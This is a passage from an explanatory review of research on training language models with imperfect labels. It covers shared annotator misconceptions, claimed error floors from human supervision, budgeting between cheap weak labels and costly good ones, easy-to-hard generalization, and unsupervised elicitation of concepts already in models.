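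They also tested the method with people, who had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 responses and up to a minute for each comparison. One participant explained a random forest, a statistical method, as a forest missing from maps, and another replaced this with a correct explanation. Refinement again did better than DPO over two rounds. However, the results looked most like those from the simulations with reliable comparisons, so the task was probably too easy to show how well the method works with poor human judges.

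### Errors without disagreement

All of these methods need something that separates good labels from bad ones, such as a second annotator, the model's own predictions or a judge. They fail when an error is common to everything they compare. Chew and colleagues' framework shows why. They write an annotator's label as a sum:

label = correct value + error from the example itself + annotator's stable error + momentary error

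Every annotator makes the same error from the example, so it cancels out when we compare their labels, as the supervisors' shared errors did earlier.

Suppose three annotators share a misconception that affects 5% of true-or-false questions, and each also misclicks independently 5% of the time. About 9.5% of their labels are wrong. If the developer keeps only the questions on which all three agree, about 5% of the remaining labels are wrong, and more than 99% of those errors come from the misconception. The filter nearly halves the error rate by removing almost all the random errors. In the earlier calculation, this kind of cleaning could make training select the rater concept sooner.

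More elaborate filters can have the same problem. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) uses automatic labelers to judge the steps of biological reasoning. It considers a label more reliable if the labelers agree on that step and on the 20 most similar steps. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that these reliability scores match the probability that a label is correct. If the labelers share a misconception, this assumption fails, because they would also agree on similar false steps.

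REALM would treat mistaken annotators as reliable if the pretrained model shared their misconception. Its simulations don't test this, because even the "systematic" errors differ from one annotator to the next. A trust network could learn to give a misconception a high score if its training labels contain that misconception. In label refinement, a judge can be right 80% of the time overall and still choose a popular misconception in every comparison that involves it. The confidence loss and the independent labeler in the decision-encoder study have the same weakness.

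Annotators with different backgrounds may share fewer misconceptions, and checks against reference works can reveal errors that all the annotators make. But two of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed warned that reference labels always miss the kinds of error that their examples don't represent.

### Do human labels impose an error floor?

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, turns this problem into a general limit. The claim is that a model trained mainly on human judgments has an error floor, which neither more labels nor a larger model can remove. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

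1. Everything the model learns about the target comes through human supervision.
2. With enough labels, training reaches the best possible fit to them.
3. Whatever fits the labels best has an error at least *γ* above the lowest achievable error on the target, where *γ* is greater than zero.

The model's error on the target therefore ends up at least *γ* above the lowest achievable level. The proof is valid, but its third assumption is almost the same as its conclusion. In the example of 200 answers, "what these people believe" fits the labels best and is wrong on 5% of the answers, so *γ* is five percentage points. The theorem doesn't show that human labels generally have this property.

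Random errors usually don't create a floor, because the target concept still fits the labels best when the error rate is below one half. Rodriguez Dominguez nevertheless lists annotation noise as one of three sources of the floor, along with distorted preferences and the limits of what people can express.

If 20% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, and both answers are equally common, a label carries only about 0.28 bits of information about the correct answer. A trained model may still get the full bit, because it can combine many labels into a rule and apply the rule to the example itself. The information-theoretic version of the argument overlooks this possibility when it treats 0.28 bits as a cap on the information a trained model can have about the answer.

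The experiments are also weak support for the theorem. Small models trained on human preferences chose the preferred response less than half the time, which is worse than chance. One model's accuracy rose from 35% to 46% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 16,000 pairs, which doesn't look like a floor on error. On math problems, accuracy rose from 70% with human-style scores alone to 100% when an extra signal was added, but that signal compared each answer with the correct one, so perfect accuracy was guaranteed.

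The first assumption is doubtful when training selects a concept the model already has, because a pretrained model may know things its labelers don't. Rodriguez Dominguez counts human-written text as part of human supervision, but that text includes specialists' work and reports of measurements, which can contradict the labelers' misconceptions even if their labels never do. With unlimited labels that all support a misconception, this knowledge would eventually stop mattering, because under the second assumption the model fits the labels as well as possible.

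A model trained on few labels can have an error rate below the floor. The idealized learner did after 20 labels, when it still favored "true", but by 200 labels the extra evidence had raised its error rate to the floor.

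## Many cheap labels or few good ones on a fixed budget

Accurate labels usually cost more, so a developer with a fixed budget has to buy fewer labels to get better ones. Mallen and Belrose tested this trade-off. They priced a good label at one unit and a weak label at a tenth of a unit, then looked for the mix that produced the most accurate model at each budget. The unit is fictitious, and one reliable label could cost far more than a dollar in the tasks they have in mind, such as finding security flaws in complex software.

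Mallen and Belrose got the weak labels from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which they had fine-tuned on 8,000 correctly labeled examples. The student, Llama-3 8B, has 16 times as many parameters. It had to judge whether answers to questions about science, short texts and everyday situations were right or wrong. They fine-tuned it first on weak labels and then on good labels for different examples, and skipped a stage if the budget included no labels for it. The budget also included the labels they used to decide when to stop each stage.

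The budget leaves out the 8,000 correct labels used to produce the weak ones, which would have cost almost twice the largest budget in the paper's tables. The small model represents a cheap labeler that already exists, such as a hurried crowd worker.

### Why the best purchase changes with the budget

On average across five tasks, buying only weak labels worked best at budgets of up to 64 units. A mix worked best at 256 to 512 units, and buying only good labels worked best from 1,024 units. Mallen and Belrose call these the quantity-dominant, mixed and quality-dominant regimes.

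With a budget of 64 units, a developer can buy 64 good labels or 640 weak ones. In either case, the student would still improve with more labels of the same kind. The weak labels are correct often enough to improve the student, and ten of them improve it more than one good label does.

With 256 units, a developer could buy 2,560 weak labels, but the student would get most of the benefit well before using them all. More weak labels would then add little, while good labels could still correct the weak labels' errors. Since 256 good labels are too few to train the student well on their own, it is best to buy many weak labels and some good ones. With 1,024 units, good labels alone bring the student close to its best accuracy, so weak labels can add little.

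Random errors in the weak labels would not easily explain this pattern on their own. In the classical calculation, a label with error rate *e* is worth (1 − 2*e*)² of a clean label, whatever the budget. Labels that are 70% accurate would each be worth 16% of a clean one, so ten of them would always be a better buy than one clean label, and a mix would never be best. A mix makes sense only if weak labels lose value faster than good ones as they accumulate, which can happen when the student starts to copy the weak labels' systematic errors.

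The effect of price also suggests a limit on what weak labels can do. In runs that used a version of Burns and colleagues' confidence loss, Mallen and Belrose cut the price of a weak label from a tenth of a unit to a hundredth, so the same budget could buy ten times as many. Accuracy rose from 69% to 75% with a budget of 65 units, but stayed at 76% with 257 units and at 82% with 1,025.

### One allocation worked by hand

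The table gives the accuracy of the basic method, without the confidence loss, on three of the five tasks. Mallen and Belrose report the best weak share as a fraction of all labels, and the label counts follow from that fraction if the developer spends the whole budget. The last column gives the best accuracy when a weak label costs half as much as a good one.

| Budget | Accuracy | Weak share of labels | Weak labels | Good labels | Accuracy with half-price weak labels |
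|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70% | 100% | 650 | 0 | 56% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% | 1,217 | 135 | 63% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% | 421 | 983 | 80% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0 | 4,097 | 87% |

If 90% of the labels bought with the 257-unit budget are weak, every ten labels include nine weak ones at 0.1 units each and one good one at 1 unit, for a total of 1.9 units. The budget covers about 135 such groups, or 1,217 weak labels and 135 good ones. The weak labels cost 122 units and the good ones 135, so less than half the budget goes to weak labels even though they make up nine-tenths of the set. These figures are approximate, because a share that rounds to 90% is consistent with anywhere from about 90 to 165 good labels.

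In the table, the best purchase at 1,025 units still includes 30% weak labels, although on average over five tasks the best purchase includes none from 1,024 units. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because those weak labels cost only 42 of the 1,025 units and add little accuracy. When weak labels cost half as much as good ones, the best purchase at this budget was good labels only, and the student reached 80%. That purchase is the same whatever weak labels cost, so adding them at the lower price gained about two points, which is no more than the typical variation between repeated runs.

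At small budgets, the weak labels matter much more, and buying only a few good labels was the worst choice. The last column is an upper limit on what good labels alone can do, because a developer with half-price weak labels could also have bought only good ones. That limit is 56% at 65 units and 63% at 257 units, far below the 70% and 77% that the student reached with cheap weak labels.

Part of this comes from how Mallen and Belrose trained the student. They gave it a new, randomly initialized output layer, so it had to learn from the labels how to express even answers it already represented. The examples used to decide when to stop training also had to come from the small set of good labels. A method that made better use of each label would favor good labels at smaller budgets.

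### Larger models need fewer good labels

Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment with larger students on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. An older OpenAI model supplied weak labels that were 70.2% accurate. Neither 256 nor 1,024 good labels reliably brought out Llama-3 8B's existing knowledge, but the same numbers brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten good labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, so Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which buying weak labels would have been better for this model.

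The GPT-4o-mini result looks most like pure selection. If ten good labels are enough, a developer who buys a hundred weak ones for the same price gains nothing. But model size may not be the only reason for this result. GPT-4o-mini had already gone through post-training, which may have made exam questions especially easy for it, and it kept its original output layer. OpenAI's fine-tuning service may also include optimizations that the Llama runs lacked. Mallen and Belrose see only weak evidence that the mixed regime moves to smaller budgets as models grow.

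The best choice also depends on how good the weak labels are. When they came from a four-billion-parameter model instead of a half-billion-parameter one, training on weak labels alone did better, and mixing weak and good labels had less of an advantage.

### Prompts and uncertain examples

Putting two solved examples before each question, in both training and testing, raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at 65 units and from 82% to 84% at 1,025 units, but made no difference at 257 units. The quality of the labels on the solved examples hardly affected accuracy, but the quality of the fine-tuning labels affected it a great deal. The solved examples probably make the task more prominent in the model, while the fine-tuning labels determine what the model treats as correct.

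Using solved examples without fine-tuning gave 58% accuracy for only five units, but larger budgets didn't improve it. The confidence loss didn't help at any of the four budgets in the table, which is consistent with Burns and colleagues' results for smaller students.

They also tried uncertainty sampling. After training on the weak labels, they bought good labels for the examples where the student's predicted probability was closest to 50%. At 257 units, accuracy rose from 77% to 79%. At 1,025 units or more there was no gain, which makes sense because choosing which examples to label matters less when good labels are plentiful. The method also takes longer, since training has to pause while someone labels the chosen examples. With human labelers, uncertainty sampling may miss misconceptions that the student learned from the weak labels and is already confident about.

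### What the experiment leaves open

The weak labels came from a model, so the exact budgets may not carry over to labels from people. If a pretrained model imitates people more easily than it imitates a small model, human weak labels would stop helping sooner, and good labels would become the better buy at a smaller budget. The opposite could happen if human errors are mostly slips.

Each task had only two possible answers. Mallen and Belrose expect additional problems with open-ended answers and with reinforcement learning, where a model may rarely produce an answer worth rewarding. Their benchmarks also contain too many errors to test whether a model is more than 99% reliable. They suggest that good labels could matter more at that level because they settle unusual cases, or could matter less because the model already has a clear representation of the task. A misconception that affects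 one answer in a hundred would hardly change the averages in the table, but it could keep a model from exceeding 99%.

A developer could estimate the best split for a particular task from a small trial. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats a related choice, between two kinds of human judgment about AI-generated outputs, as an optimization problem. It starts with a small labeled set, then gives each remaining example a probability of receiving each kind of judgment. It chooses the probabilities that make the final estimate least variable without exceeding the expected budget. Minimizing variability works well for random errors but less well for shared misconceptions, which can make an estimate wrong without making it more variable.

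### Five clean labels per category, or a thousand

Earlier research on weak supervision, which uses labels from sources such as keyword rules, had already studied combining weak and clean labels. The results seem to conflict. In *Weaker Than You Think* (2023), five clean examples per category were enough to remove most of the advantage of elaborate methods for learning from weak labels. In *Stronger Than You Think* (2025), weak supervision was still useful on some tasks with 1,000 clean labels.

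The two studies make different comparisons. Many elaborate methods for training on weak labels use a small clean set to choose settings or decide when to stop. *Weaker Than You Think* tests a simpler alternative, which is to train on the weak labels in the ordinary way and then train on that clean set. The result counts against the elaborate methods but not against weak labels, because the simpler alternative uses them too.

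*Stronger Than You Think* tests whether the weak labels are useful at all. It trains one model on weak labels, another on weak labels and then clean ones, and a third on clean labels only. It counts weak labels as useful as long as either of the first two models significantly outperforms the third. A developer could therefore find that five clean labels per category make an elaborate method pointless, but that the weak labels are still useful until there are 1,000 clean ones.

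The tasks also differ. *Stronger Than You Think* found the greatest need for clean labels on tasks that have many categories or require specialist knowledge. Five labels per category means ten labels for a task with two categories and 400 for a task with 80. A pretrained model is also less likely to already represent a specialist's categories, so it may have to learn them from the labels.

The number of categories can't be the whole explanation, though. Mallen and Belrose used tasks with only two answers, and weak labels were still worth buying at several hundred units. Their tasks required understanding a passage or a social situation, which is probably harder to bring out of a model than whether a review is positive. "Five per category" is therefore a poor general rule, even for yes-or-no labels.

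*Weaker Than You Think* also found that the most valuable clean labels were the ones that contradicted the weak labels. A clean label that agrees with the weak one mostly repeats what the model has already learned. This fits the earlier calculation, where correcting a shared mistake changed the odds much more than adding another undisputed answer. A developer who can guess which topics the cheap labelers get wrong should use the good labels on those topics.

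### When weak labels cost almost nothing

Language models have made some weak labels so cheap that their price hardly matters. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) used a language model to label 11,451 tweets and compared the results with 1,497 human labels. All the machine labels, including a test of three candidate models, cost less than 70 US cents.

With 1,497 labels of each kind, the four classifiers trained on human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher on F1 than those trained on machine labels. F1 combines the share of relevant tweets a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Using all 11,451 machine labels, 7.6 times as many, cost almost nothing and reduced the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. If the people who labeled the test tweets had the same habits as those who labeled the training tweets, part of the remaining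 gap may reflect agreement with those habits rather than accuracy.

*How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) describes a similar limit for cheap data with no added errors. The task is to sort news articles in an African language by topic, using some labeled articles borrowed from other African languages. With the borrowed articles, a model trained on 25 to 100 labels in the target language did as well as one trained on several times as many labels without them. Once the target language had more than a few hundred labels, the borrowed articles reduced accuracy, and the paper advises dropping them. The model trained on both kinds of article together, so training on the borrowed ones first might have avoided some of the loss.

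The same paper shows that hardware costs matter as well as label costs. A simple word-pattern model needed about 400 labels to reach 90% of its best performance. A large pretrained model reached about 93% of its best with ten examples per topic, or about 40 labels. One would expect this tenfold reduction if pretraining had already supplied most of the needed distinctions. But the large model needs a graphics processor, while the simple one runs on a laptop, so the simple model with 400 labels is cheaper for many of the people who would use these systems.

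Another option is to repeat weak labeling in stages. *Trust Functions* trained a student on filtered weak labels, had that student label examples for a larger one, and repeated the process. On chess puzzles, the final 14-billion-parameter model reached 48.2% accuracy, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model supplied all the labels and 40.0% when training used the same number of official solutions. A full budget would also include the correctly labeled puzzles used to train the filter, and a developer would have to compare using them this way with training the student on them directly.

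### Easy questions as a source of clean labels

A developer can also buy clean labels cheaply by having people label only the questions they find easy. The developer then hopes that the model will apply the same concept to the hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) contrasts this approach with weak-to-strong generalization.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how well this works with

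share recovered = (easy training − no training) / (hard training − no training)

where each term is accuracy on hard questions. This works like PGR, except that the baseline is the untrained model and not the supervisor. For Llama-2 70B, with only eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, the share was between 70% and 100% on tests of science, general knowledge and math. They tried six human measures of difficulty, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps.

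They then tested two realistic disadvantages of hard questions. In the first experiment, which used linear probes trained on 10 to 320 examples, a hard label cost twice as much as an easy one. For the same money, training on easy questions worked better more often than not, even though the test contained only hard ones. In the second experiment, hard questions were mislabeled twice as often as easy ones. On high-school and college science questions, training on the easy ones worked better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

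Both ratios are rough assumptions. Hase and colleagues support the price ratio by noting that their dataset has about twice as many high-school questions as college ones, which is thin evidence about the cost of labels. The error ratio has better support, since experts score about 90% on the full exam collection and at most 72% on a set of difficult graduate-level questions. The models may also have seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

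Training questions can be too easy. On college science questions, the share recovered was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples lead a model to answer according to a representation of truthfulness that doesn't depend on difficulty, which would mean that training selects a concept the model already has.

### Easy for whom?

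Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They defined difficulty by how thousands of language models had answered each question, using a formula from educational testing:

P(model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(ability − difficulty))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, not an error rate. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, then fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time. Training helped most on groups similar in difficulty to the training group. On groups of very different difficulty, models sometimes did worse than before training.

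The two results conflict less than they seem to, because questions that are hard for people are often not hard for models. Most human measures of difficulty had little or no correlation with the one Kordi and colleagues used. A set of questions that people find easy may therefore include many that are hard for models. Human difficulty determines how many labels are wrong, while difficulty for the model seems to matter more for how far the training carries over, so the best labels to buy may be for questions that are easy for people but hard for models.

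When the labels are equally clean, hard examples can be much better than easy ones. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) describes training a translation model to use specified technical terms. The training sets were the same size, and all the examples passed the same quality checks. Term accuracy rose from 78.7% with only easy examples to 89.9% with only hard ones. A set that was one-quarter hard produced 71% of that gain, so if hard examples cost twice as much as easy ones, a developer could get most of it for a quarter of the extra money.

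*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports the same preference in reinforcement learning, where the budget limits the number of problems with reference answers. One reason may be that a model learns nothing from a problem if its attempts are all correct or all wrong. But the evidence for transfer to harder problems is slim. On a 15-question competition, the model scored 40.0% after training on hard problems and 33.3% after training on easy ones, a difference of one question.

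### Clean labels that leave the choice open

Easy questions have another weakness when training selects a concept. If people label all of them correctly, the labels fit both "true" and the rater concept, so which one the model learns depends on its prior.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested cases in which something other than truth is more salient to a model. For one method, they trained a linear probe on correctly labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder tasks. When they added to math problems a character who agreed with one of two solutions at random, accuracy fell by more than ten points for most of their methods. They also asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, but the linear probe's answers matched the statements' political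 leaning more closely than their truth.

The probe did better at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 with Llama 3.1 8B. Comparing numbers is very different from judging politics or computer code, so clean labels for easy questions closer to the target task might have worked better. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning.

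Developers can also train a model without buying any labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Models trained on these labels matched models trained on correct labels on benchmarks of truthfulness and grade-school math. On a helpfulness benchmark, they did better than models trained on crowd workers' labels. The researchers also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. Its average scores were comparable to those of a version trained on production-grade human labels, though it did better in chat and safety and worse in math and code.

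These results are strong evidence that the models already had the concepts. But the search finds whichever concept makes the labels most predictable, and Canavan and colleagues found that related methods also picked up political leaning when the target was truth. They added easy labeled examples to rule out the wrong concepts, but this helped only sometimes. A developer would still need some correct labels for examples where truth and other concepts would give different labels, if only to find out which concept the training had selected.
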